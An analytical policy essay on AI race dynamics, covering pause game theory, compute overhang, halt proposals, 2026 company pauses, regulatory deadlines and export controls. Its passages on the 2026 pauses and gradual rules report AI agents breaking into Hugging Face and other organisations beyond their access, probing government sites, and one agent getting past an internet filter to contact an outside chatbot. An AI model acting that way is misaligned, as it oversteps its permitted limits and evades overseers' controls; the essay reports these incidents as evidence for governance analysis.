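Let C be the cost of catastrophe compared with the benefit of winning safely, so that C = 3 means catastrophe is three times as bad as winning is good. Let P be the leader's chance of winning if both states make the same choice. When the loser gets nothing and the better-placed state usually wins, the conditions for pausing are:

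Leader pauses even if the laggard races: C is at least 19.7(1 − P) − 1

Laggard pauses if the leader does: C is at least 5.2P − 1

A longer lead raises P, which makes the leader more willing to pause but the laggard less willing, because the laggard's only real hope is to race. The next table shows which values of C lead to each world. On this scale, racing adds the equivalent of 0.15 to a state's capability.

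| Size of the lead | Preemption | Subversion | Trust | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 1.6 | Never | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| 0.2 | Below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | Never | Above 3.6 |
| 0.4 | Never | Below 4.1 | Never | Above 4.1 |

Suppose the lead is 0.4 and C is 3. If both states pause, the laggard has a 1.8% chance of winning. If it races while the leader pauses, its chance rises to 7.6%, and although winning this way is dangerous, racing is still worth more to it than pausing. The leader still has a 92% chance of winning in that case, and the chance of catastrophe is about 1%, compared with 15% if both race.

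A pausing leader can still win in this model because its "pause" means working with maximum safety but somewhat more slowly, as a responsible leader does when it uses its lead to reduce risk. If the leader stopped for good, the laggard would eventually win by racing, and the chance of catastrophe would return to 15%. Subversion therefore supports a careful leader with a long lead, but argues strongly against a permanent halt that binds only that leader.

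A leader in the Subversion world could make the laggard less desperate by sharing the benefits of AI. If the lead were 0.2 and losing left the laggard with 30% of the value of winning safely, the laggard would agree to pause once C reached 2.2 instead of 3.6. Sharing can therefore turn Subversion into Safe Harmony.

Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of uncontrolled AI is growing, which would make a moratorium easier to sustain. They cite petitions, American opinion polls and the Bletchley Declaration, a 2023 statement on AI risks that 28 countries signed. But in Subversion the laggard's fear is the one that matters, and American polls are weak evidence of how Beijing would weigh catastrophe against defeat.

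### Overhang

A halt can also cause problems later by creating an overhang, which is computing power or know-how that accumulates during the pause and allows a sudden jump in AI capabilities afterwards. Factories may keep making chips while nobody trains larger models, and researchers may keep finding more efficient methods. When the halt ends, developers can use all of this at once.

Gan's assumptions give a rough idea of how large the effect could be. He assumes that the supply of chips doubles every six months, and that four times as many chips make research twice as fast. Suppose everyone pauses at the start of takeoff and then goes at full speed:

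| Length of pause | Length of the takeoff that follows |
|---|---|
| None | 18 months |
| 1 year | 11 months |
| 2 years | 6.5 months |
| 3 years | 3.6 months |
| 5 years | 1 month |

A five-year pause still delays the end of takeoff by more than three and a half years, and researchers can use that time. But it compresses the takeoff into a month, which would leave regulators and safety teams little chance to notice a problem and respond. Gan's risk estimates don't include this danger, because in his equations a step in capability adds the same step hazard however quickly it happens.

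The size of the overhang depends on what the halt covers. If the supply of chips doubled only once a year during a two-year pause, the takeoff afterward would last about 11 months instead of 6.5. A long halt might reduce chip production anyway, since companies would have less reason to buy chips for training. The AI Futures Project compares unused computing power to "dry tinder" and proposes pairing an international agreement with "mutually assured compute destruction". Limits on chips are less effective at containing advances in know-how, because a more efficient method could get more out of the existing chips.

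A leader that halts alone can benefit from its own overhang. If it keeps buying chips and improving its methods, it can speed up again when a rival gets close. But it then goes through the most dangerous part of takeoff quickly, with a rival close behind.

### The case for halting

The argument for a responsible leader fails if alignment takes longer than any lead would last. Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, warn in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that learning to shape the goals of such systems could take decades. If so, a responsible leader with a one-year lead could still end up with a system it cannot control, and so could not use it to stop other projects or stabilize anything else.

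They rate four scenarios by how much risk each carries:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The US National Project, a government race to superintelligence, comes closest to the strategy of a responsible leader. To succeed, it must keep its lead, avoid war, keep powerful AI away from terrorists, overcome limits on hardware and software, build AI that does what its makers intend, turn its technical lead into a decisive advantage, and prevent its own officials from seizing power. Light-Touch is roughly the present situation, in which private companies develop AI with little government control. Threat of Sabotage resembles Hendrycks and colleagues'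 MAIM.

These ratings are judgments, and they favor the halt because the low risks in the first row apply only once the world has achieved it. Barnett and Scher do count the difficulty of achieving a halt as a drawback. A halt that half the major developers ignored would belong in a different row. They also acknowledge that a halt isn't a complete strategy, because people would still have to work out how to resume safely.

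Their case rests both on alignment being hard and on a leader being a poor judge of its own responsibility. Its staff believe in the project, its investors or generals want results, and a rival always seems close enough to justify one more step. Barnett and Scher list how a national project could recognize that its strategy is too dangerous as an open research question. A government that relies on its own judgment is assuming that this question has been answered.

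For now, Barnett and Scher ask for the ability to halt, which they call an Off Switch. Governments would track advanced chips, agree on who can order a shutdown and prepare to enforce one that lasts years. This commits nobody to halting today, and it would also help a responsible leader, because it could stop a racing laggard. The main danger is that whoever controls the switch could abuse it. Barnett and Scher propose to limit this with a treaty that puts the same duties on every country and gives several of them a part in enforcement.

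### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project proposes to replace the leader's lead with an agreement. *AI 2040* describes a future in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it "Plan A" and presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, explains how it would work:

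1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and locate the existing ones.
2. They move the chips to licensed data centers that each side can inspect.
3. From the early 2030s, they raise a shared ceiling on AI capability, at the same rate and at the same time.
4. In the mid-2030s, they pause at about the level of the best human experts and use those AI systems, under heavy guard, to work on alignment.
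5. They allow superintelligence only once they are very confident that it will be safe.

China would have a reason to agree because it is behind and the deal would guarantee it a tie. The United States would give up a lead of less than a year and accept about a decade of slower progress.

According to Alexander, the planners think that inspectors could find about 98.5% of existing chips and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The inspection technology is one or two years from being ready. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo, report that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion and that inspections would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data center. These figures come from people who support the plan, and nobody has tried inspections on this scale.

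Plan A keeps capability rising because its designers also worry about going too slowly. Agreements between rivals tend to break down. The New START treaty on nuclear weapons expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years before the United States left. Secret projects also advance every year. As chips and methods improve, training a dangerous system may eventually take only a few scattered computers, which inspectors could not find. Alexander adds that a long delay would leave the world exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which safe AI might help prevent.

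Supporters of a longer halt answer that these deadlines are partly a choice. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter argued for restricting the spread of some research as well as limiting chips, because researchers might discover and publish a method that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware. One of the planners replied that Plan A already tries to slow this kind of progress, and that banning researchers from sharing ideas would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks. He also said that Plan S, the project's alternative with a longer halt, might be even better than Plan A.

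If takeoff would have been slow anyway, Plan A sacrifices a lot for little benefit. The two countries would have put their most valuable industry under foreign inspection and delayed useful products to prevent a sudden takeoff that was not going to happen. Alexander says that none of this would matter much if AI were heading only for modest gains in the 2040s, but the delays would still matter to the companies and patients who had to wait.

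### The company pauses of 2026

In 2026 two leading AI companies briefly stopped some of their own work. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks and held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra*, published in September. Anthropic's models had broken into three outside organizations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on August 31, Anthropic said it had halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

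On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI then announced a broader pause covering all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters reported on September 28 that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted limits in internal tests.

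These pauses show that a leading company can interrupt expensive work when something goes wrong, but they are weak evidence about whether it would halt for longer. The August pauses lasted only weeks and covered only part of each company's work. Both companies were reacting to incidents that had already embarrassed them, which is easier than stopping because of a danger that nobody has seen yet. The new incident in September also suggests that OpenAI's first pause did not fix the underlying problem.

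They also don't show whether rivals would slow down too. Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, within a week of OpenAI's September announcement, but Google must have done most of the training earlier. In any case, two weeks is too short to change much. By Gan's estimate of the value of a month's delay in a race, a two-week delay by all three companies would lower a 75% chance of catastrophe to about 74%.

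Anthropic's change of policy is more informative about whether a leader will use its lead to reduce risk. The company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

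The new rule makes sense if a lone pause achieves as little as it does in Gan's model. A company with no lead would then give up its position and lower the total risk only slightly. But Anthropic decides for itself what counts as a significant lead, and it weakened the promise while competition was intense, when keeping the promise would have hurt it most. A government that plans to rely on a responsible company should therefore ask what would stop that company from changing its policy again.

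In June 2026, OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* called for democratic processes, rather than "any one lab, company, or special interest group", to decide the pace of AI. OpenAI stopped training three months later, but it was still up to the company to decide when to resume.

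## Relying on gradual rules and talks when progress is fast

Governments could take decisions about the pace of AI out of companies' hands, but they usually work slowly. A legislature passes a law, officials write technical standards, companies get time to comply, and diplomats meet a few times a year. This helps in a slow takeoff, because each round of rules can correct the mistakes of the last, but in a fast takeoff the first round may come too late.

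### The case for gradual policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did. New AI methods can arrive suddenly, but companies then have to turn them into products, and organizations have to change how they work before the products make much difference.

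Electricity hardly showed up in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned whole plants around production lines. Generative AI seems to be spreading faster, since 40% of American adults used it in August 2024. But most used it so rarely that it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of its predictions repeated what doctors already knew. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such failures to keep organizations cautious. They also expect a system that misinterprets its instructions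 to fail at minor tasks before anyone trusts it with major ones.

If AI spreads slowly, regulators can deal with it one industry at a time. Steamboat operators and meatpackers competed by cutting corners on safety until regulation made them bear the cost of accidents. Among self-driving car developers, the aggressive Cruise lost its license and fell behind the more careful Waymo.

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly recommend building resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover. Their measures include early warning systems, mandatory incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They doubt that anyone can put meaningful probabilities on AI catastrophe, so they prefer policies that stay useful, or at least harmless, if their own assumptions are wrong.

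"AI as Normal Technology" rejects nonproliferation (limiting who can obtain powerful AI) on the grounds that it makes a society more fragile. If only a few companies may build advanced models, thousands of products will share the same flaws, as Windows computers did when worms spread among them in the 2000s. Defenders also lose useful tools, while determined attackers still train their own models. As training gets cheaper, the government has to watch ever more people and computers to enforce the same limit. A single leak could then give dangerous capabilities to everyone in a society that had neglected its other defenses.

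This is a strong argument against drastic measures in a slow takeoff with strong defense, but it is less convincing as an argument that restrictions gain little. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan say that nonproliferation can gain at most a few months because open models follow so closely. But in the earlier example, where defenders need nine months to prepare, a four-month delay cut average exposure by 69%.

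### Dangers that don't wait for adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of a fast takeoff, so they don't plan for one. They think AI research will be automated gradually, and that the speed of research matters little because the risks come mainly from deployment. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large gap for anyone worried about rival states.

Kapoor and Narayanan accept in their 2026 essay that attackers can cause harm without waiting for slow organizations to adopt AI. Their argument about misuse therefore depends on strong defense, not slow adoption. They point out that free automated tools have long found software flaws on a scale no person could match, and became core tools for defenders. But they think AI may again upset the balance between attackers and defenders, with schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

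AI companies can also use their own new models for AI research the day they are ready, without waiting for a regulator's approval or rebuilding a factory. A model can do damage without having any customers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and they didn't need to be trusted with minor tasks first because they broke into systems nobody had given them access to. The attack was not a catastrophe, but it is evidence against treating deployment as the main source of risk.

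The forum post *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI's effects may be gradual at first but not stay gradual. In Gan's model of a full-speed takeoff, capability takes about 15 months to get halfway to its final level and only 3 more to reach it. Gan assumes that three-quarters of the danger falls in those last 3 months. A government that waited for clear evidence of a fast takeoff would have very little time left to respond.

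Narayanan and Kapoor call most of their resilience measures "no regret" policies, meaning that they help however AI develops. Such policies can still have regret in the sense defined earlier. In the worked example, when the lead is short, takeoff is fast and attack is favored, carrying on scored 20 and halting scored 45. If better incident reporting raised the 20 to 23, it would not backfire, but carrying on would still score 22 points less than halting, the best choice. Gradual rules do the most damage in a fast takeoff if a government treats them as a substitute for a slowdown it could have negotiated.

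### Legal deadlines and the growth of AI capability

The length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, has recently doubled roughly every four months. The table shows how much it would grow between October 1, 2026 and the start of several legal duties if it kept doubling every four months, with a much slower pace for comparison.

| Legal duty | Start | Growth if doubling takes 4 months | Growth if doubling takes 12 months |
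|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | 1.7 times | 1.2 times |
| EU duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring | December 2, 2027 | 11 times | 2.2 times |
| Illinois's audits of AI developers | 2028 | At least 13 times | At least 2.4 times |
| EU duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2028 | 45 times | 3.6 times |

At the faster pace, task length would double three times in the year before the EU's December 2027 deadline, an eightfold increase. If AI systems could do two days of skilled work at the start of that year, new ones could do sixteen days' worth by the end. Task length doesn't measure danger, and the doubling may slow. But officials who write rules for the earlier systems might not foresee what the later ones can do.

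The EU's duties for high-risk uses were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law that took effect in late July postponed them by 16 months because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. At the faster pace, task length would grow sixteenfold during that delay, which is almost as long as Gan's entire 18-month takeoff. Even after the new deadline, a type of system already on the market doesn't have to meet the duties until its design changes significantly.

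These duties would not slow a takeoff even if they started tomorrow, because they address problems such as bias, unreliable behavior and weak security in particular uses. Separate EU duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025. Legislators can move faster when a harm is specific and already visible. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amending law bans new categories of AI, including systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban on those systems starts a year before the first high-risk duties.

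New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act creates a state office with power to write rules for frontier developers, which will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

The final RAISE Act is weaker than the original. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that lawmakers cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even the larger fine is 0.6% of $500 million, the yearly revenue a company must exceed to count as a large developer. The original law used computing power instead of revenue to decide which companies counted as large. Last year's revenue is a poor guide in a fast takeoff,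 because a new company could train a dangerous model before it has sold anything.

Talks between governments can fall behind in the same way. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* reports that the United States and China resumed official talks on AI in May 2026 after a break that began in 2024. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every four months, it would grow 64-fold during a two-year break.

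### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The document is one page long. As the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies agreed to four layers of control:

1. Controls during training and deployment that cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and that keep models from hacking or gaining unintended access to computer systems.
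2. An internal team that checks these controls and fixes problems.
3. An independent outside auditor.
4. A committee of the board that reviews the audits and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord has no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) adds that the accord's controls don't appear to apply to the wider industry. The accord also sets no limit on speed.

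Audits could still make the race less dangerous. If they led every company to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's model would fall from 75% to about 54%. However, the accord doesn't require that increase. If a common rule also limited speed, the chance would fall to about 4%.

The accord might gain force in other ways. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name* (2026) notes that voluntary commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. Courts might hold a company liable for falling short. But lawsuits take years and usually follow the harm, so this would help mainly in a slow takeoff. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. A binding version could help in a fast takeoff if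 it also covered the speed of development, because the auditors would already be working inside the companies.

The accord risks taking the place of a law. Baker Botts says the administration has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation in favor of what Trump calls "tremendous self-policing". The administration might have opposed such legislation anyway, so the accord may have changed little.

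### Whether slow institutions help in an emergency

Supporters of gradual policy can reply that emergency measures depend on institutions that take years to build. A government can't halt large training runs unless it knows where the chips are, employs people who understand the test results and has legal authority to act. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, makes this argument about proposals by the think tank Institute for Progress to prepare for automated AI research. He compares them to adding pedals and sensors to a car, which would make it easier to slow down or change course in a crisis.

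The incidents of summer 2026 partly support this reply. Hugging Face reported the July attack to the FBI before it knew who was responsible, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used its existing powers to investigate several AI companies, and Baker Botts expects the agency to compel testimony and documents. Neither agency needed a new law. But Axios reported that the FTC's investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, so the investigation may not have been a response to the attack.

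A reporting law might also have given an earlier warning. The newsletter *AI 185 Preference Cascade* describes a "Wiki Incident" that happened before the Hugging Face attack and that OpenAI chose not to disclose. If New York's 72-hour rule had been in force and the incident had met the law's definition, state officials would have heard about it.

New measures took longer. The White House accord came about 11 weeks after the attack. On October 4, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. It first met in late October, about 15 weeks after the attack, and its report is due around the beginning of February 2027, 120 days after the announcement. By then, at the faster pace, AI would be able to complete tasks more than three times as long as it could at the time of the attack. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to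 ban superintelligence, which has no legal force unless it passes.

None of these steps stopped a training run, which the companies did themselves within weeks. Before the attack, the government had one new arrangement in place, a voluntary pre-release review of frontier models that Trump had ordered in June, but such a review can't prevent an accident during a company's own tests.

Eleven weeks is quick for a government, and might be quick enough early in an 18-month takeoff. But it would take up nearly all of the last three months of Gan's takeoff, and in 2026 eleven weeks produced only a promise. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves call the American record on resilience "underwhelming", because resilience requires Congress and many agencies to work well together. They warn that governments that neglect resilience now may have to take harsher and less effective measures later.

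A legislature could shorten the delay by deciding in advance which test results would trigger a temporary stop, who could order it and when it would expire. Officials would then only have to establish that a model had produced one of those results. Kapoor and Narayanan object to emergency powers that bypass normal lawmaking, but this power would come from normal lawmaking, with its limits debated beforehand. If takeoff turned out to be slow, the government might never use the power.

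## Strategies that change the conditions they were chosen for

In the earlier worked example, racing scored 60 in R2, the regime with a short lead, slow takeoff and strong defense. But a race draws money and staff into AI research. If that speeds up takeoff and gives attackers the advantage, the world moves to R3, where racing scored 25.

A strategy's score therefore belongs to the regime it produces, not the one it starts in. The corrected rule is:

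Score of strategy s in regime r = U(s, f(s, r))

Here f(s, r) is the regime that results from following strategy s in regime r, and U is how well s does in that new regime. The earlier tables assumed that f(s, r) = r, meaning that no strategy changes the regime. Regret and backfire also need to be corrected, so that all strategies start from the same regime but each is scored in the regime it leads to. This includes carrying on, since conditions can change a lot while a government does nothing new.

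f is usually uncertain. If racing in R2 has a 30% chance of causing R3, the corrected score for racing is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 25 = 49.5. This calculation treats the change as immediate, so it overstates the damage if R3 begins only late in the race.

### Self-confirming and self-undermining choices

A self-confirming choice creates the conditions that seem to justify it. Suppose Washington races because it believes Beijing is racing, but Beijing would have been content to copy American advances cheaply. Beijing sees the American effort and speeds up. American officials now have good evidence that China is racing, and they never find out what it would have done otherwise. Sullivan and Feldman write that even a China that started out uninterested in the frontier would probably "flip into racing mode overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence.

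Katzke and Futerman's illustration shows why such a mistake is hard to see afterwards. Once both states are racing, each scores one point higher by continuing than by stopping, so the race looks justified, even though each scores nine points lower than it would have under mutual restraint.

A self-undermining strategy removes a condition it relies on. For example, a developer with a year's lead might plan to spend that year on safety work before building anything more dangerous, but also publish its weights to win customers abroad. Publishing them would give away most of its lead. Racing can also shorten the lead it was supposed to protect, and it can turn a reluctant rival into a racer.

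### How racing can shorten a lead

Suppose the leader advances 1.0 unit of capability a month, the rival advances 0.8, and the gap is 6 units. The leader's lead, measured as the time the rival would need to reach the leader's present level, is 6 ÷ 0.8 = 7.5 months. After a year the gap is 8.4 units and the lead is 8.4 ÷ 0.8 = 10.5 months.

Now suppose the leader races and reaches 1.2 units a month, but the rival responds by speeding up to 1.1. After a year the leader is 14.4 units above its starting point instead of 12, and the gap has grown since the start to 7.2 units. But because the rival now covers each unit faster, the lead in months has shrunk to 7.2 ÷ 1.1, or about 6.5 months.

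The difference matters most when the leader reaches a capability level that requires long safety work. In the table, that level is 24 units above the leader's starting point.

| | Carry on | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Lead after one year | 10.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Leader reaches the dangerous level | After 24 months | After 20 months |
| Lead at that point | 13.5 months | 7.3 months |

If the safety work takes a year, the leader that carried on can do it and still be first, but the leader that raced can't, even though it arrives four months earlier.

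If the rival had not reacted, racing would have lengthened the lead after a year to 13.5 months. That gain disappears if the rival speeds up by only 13%, to about 0.91 units a month, even though the leader sped up by 20%. A smaller increase is enough for the rival because racing speeds up only the leader's new progress and adds nothing to the 6 units the leader already had.

### Export controls and China's chip industry

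Export controls slow the rival without requiring the leader to speed up. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China. If the controls lowered the rival's speed in the example from 0.8 to 0.7, the lead after a year would be 13.7 months instead of 10.5. But controls work only while China depends on foreign technology, and they give China a reason to end that dependence.

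The evidence that export controls work is strongest for chipmaking machines. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) reports that the Netherlands, under American pressure, blocked the sale of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. The machine, which prints the finest patterns on chips, would have been SMIC's first and would have arrived in 2019. With more such machines, SMIC would probably have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips. The US commerce secretary estimated that Huawei would make only 200,000 of these chips in 2025.

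CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) compares Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans and finds that Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025 and would be 17 times as powerful by late 2027. Even on generous assumptions about its output, Huawei would produce 2% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2027, down from 5% in 2025.

The gap between the two countries' models has not widened in the same way. AI Frontiers concluded in July 2025 that controls had not seriously slowed the improvement of Chinese models. In late 2026, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put the gap at six and a half months, although the United States had roughly 16 times as much AI computing power.

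Evasion explains part of this. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that China gets nearly a quarter of its computing power through remote access and another fifth from smuggled chips.

On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule against remote access. According to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026), overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies must identify their users, and chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore and several other countries need additional licenses. Gan assumes that four times as many chips double the speed of research. On that assumption, China's research would slow by about 13% if it lost a quarter of its computing power and replaced none of it, which is close to the drop from 0.8 to 0.7 in the example. If China also lost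 the smuggled chips, the slowdown would be about 26%.

Individual companies could lose much more. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) quotes a person familiar with Moonshot's operations as saying that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all overseas computing power. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

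Critics of the export controls accept most of the claims of short-term harm to China but expect the controls to strengthen it later. According to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, the Chinese government pressed companies for decades to buy Chinese chips, with disappointing results because foreign chips were better. The threat of losing foreign supplies has now led companies to buy Chinese chips. Chinese toolmakers had 10% to 15% of their home market before the controls tightened, and their share grew from 25% to 35% between 2024 and 2025. The economist Haishi Li says in Pak (2026), *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*, that Chinese chipmakers now have the whole Chinese market.

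Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) recommends selling China capable chips, though not the best ones. ITIF (2025) also argues that chip bans hasten China's rise, but it supports controls on the most advanced chipmaking machines, so the main dispute is about chips.

Market shares can make China's progress look larger than it is. The bank UBS expects domestic makers to supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. But if a country uses 100 chips, makes 40 of them and loses access to the rest, its domestic share rises to 100% even though its supply has fallen by 60%. CSIS also thinks the toolmakers' gains probably come from equipment for older kinds of chips. Huawei planned to make about 750,000 of its latest chip in 2026, far fewer than Chinese companies wanted, according to Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are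 Addicted to Nvidia Chips*.

Patents give some evidence against the idea that restrictions spur innovation. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found that American patent applications in China fell by 12% to 40% in restricted fields, compared with other fields. Chinese applications abroad fell too, perhaps because companies that had aimed at the American market had less reason to innovate. But patent applications also depend on where a company hopes to sell, so they are an indirect measure of what it can make.

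China might have pursued self-sufficiency without export controls. When the Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia's fairly advanced H200 chip in December 2025, CFR thought China's earlier refusal of a weaker Nvidia chip was almost certainly a negotiating tactic. A year later, Beijing was still effectively blocking the H200 so that companies would use Chinese chips. This weakens the case for Brookings' remedy, because offering to sell chips doesn't restore dependence if the buyer's government refuses them. But the controls may still have influenced Beijing's choice, since four years of them may have convinced it that American supplies were unreliable.

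The two sides may also be thinking of different years. Suppose controls hold the rival to 0.7 units a month for three years, and then a stronger domestic chip industry lifts it to 0.95. Without controls, it would have stayed at 0.8.

| Time from now | Lead without controls | Lead with controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10.5 months | 13.7 months |
| 3 years | 16.5 months | 17.7 months |
| 5 years | 22.5 months | 18.9 months |
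| 10 years | 37.5 months | 22.1 months |

The controls lengthen the lead for the first three and a half years and shorten it afterwards. With these invented numbers, they suit a government that expects the dangerous stage of AI development soon, and they backfire if that stage is a decade away.

This reversal happens only if the rival ends up faster than it would have been without controls. If its new chip industry only brought it back to 0.8, the controls would leave the leader permanently 4.5 months further ahead. Critics therefore have to show that China's AI developers will eventually have more computing power than if they had kept buying from Nvidia. The evidence so far shows Chinese buyers switching to domestic chips, which is not enough to establish that.

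Controls may also change what kind of AI a rival builds. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) counted how often developers copied language-model projects on the code-sharing site GitHub around four American policy events between 2022 and 2024. Weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 among developers classed as Chinese and by 0.012 among those classed as American. This fits the idea that developers who might lose access to foreign technology turn to models they can run and modify themselves.

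This is weak evidence that the four events caused the rise. Jin and colleagues guessed each developer's country from the time of day and counted 18 of the 24 hours as Chinese, so their Chinese group must include many people elsewhere. DeepSeek also published its V3 model less than four weeks after the last event, which could explain some of the rise.

Chip controls are meant to protect a lead, but they may also spread open-weight models, which is dangerous where attackers have the advantage. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that the controls may slow the training of future models but can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained.

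### Distillation and theft

A developer distills a rival's model by sending it a very large number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that blocking this would mostly affect post-training, the stage that refines how a model does particular tasks. Pretraining, which builds a model's basic abilities, depends more on computing power. Distillation is therefore most useful for updating an existing model between major releases.

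In September 2026 Anthropic said it had disrupted distillation by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot. OpenAI said it had stopped an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked part of that attempt to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the gains in its Kimi K3 model. The American companies have a commercial interest in these accusations, which don't show how much any copying helped.

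Copying ties the rival's speed to the leader's. Suppose the rival gains 0.6 units a month from its own research, plus 5% of the gap from copying. As the gap grows, the rival gains more from copying, until it moves as fast as the leader and the gap stops changing. The table shows the size of the gap at that point.

| | Leader's speed | Share of the gap copied each month | Final gap | Final lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
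| Carry on | 1.0 | 5% | 8 units | 8 months |
| Race | 1.2 | 5% | 12 units | 10 months |
| Limit copying | 1.0 | 2.5% | 16 units | 16 months |

Racing 20% faster adds two months to the lead but speeds up both sides. Halving the copying adds eight months to the lead without speeding up either side. Theft of the weights can close the whole gap at once, however long the leader took to build it.

Developers can limit distillation by hiding their models' reasoning, banning suspicious accounts or delaying releases, but all of these make the product worse for honest customers. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a stricter measure by the US government, a letter requiring a license before Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models could go to any foreign person in the world. A rule that broad also keeps the models from allies, who then have more reason to build their own or use Chinese ones.

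### Public talk of a race

Governments can change a rival's plans just by describing AI as a race. The White House called its AI plan "Winning the Race". David Sacks, President Trump's former chief AI adviser, said the United States was six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts". When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong, cheap model in January 2025, the investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's Sputnik moment. The Commerce Department then restricted sales of another Nvidia chip.

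Such talk also speeds up the leader. Sullivan and Feldman argue that when senior officials call AI leadership a national priority, companies expect favorable rules and take more risk. This may affect investment more than congressional funding would.

The effect on China is harder to establish. AI Frontiers suggests that American controls may have signaled to Chinese leaders that data centers mattered, leading state-owned companies to buy chips they didn't need. According to press reports, up to 80% of China's AI chips are unused. AI Frontiers calls the evidence for this explanation weak. If the explanation is right, the signal led China to waste resources rather than catch up.

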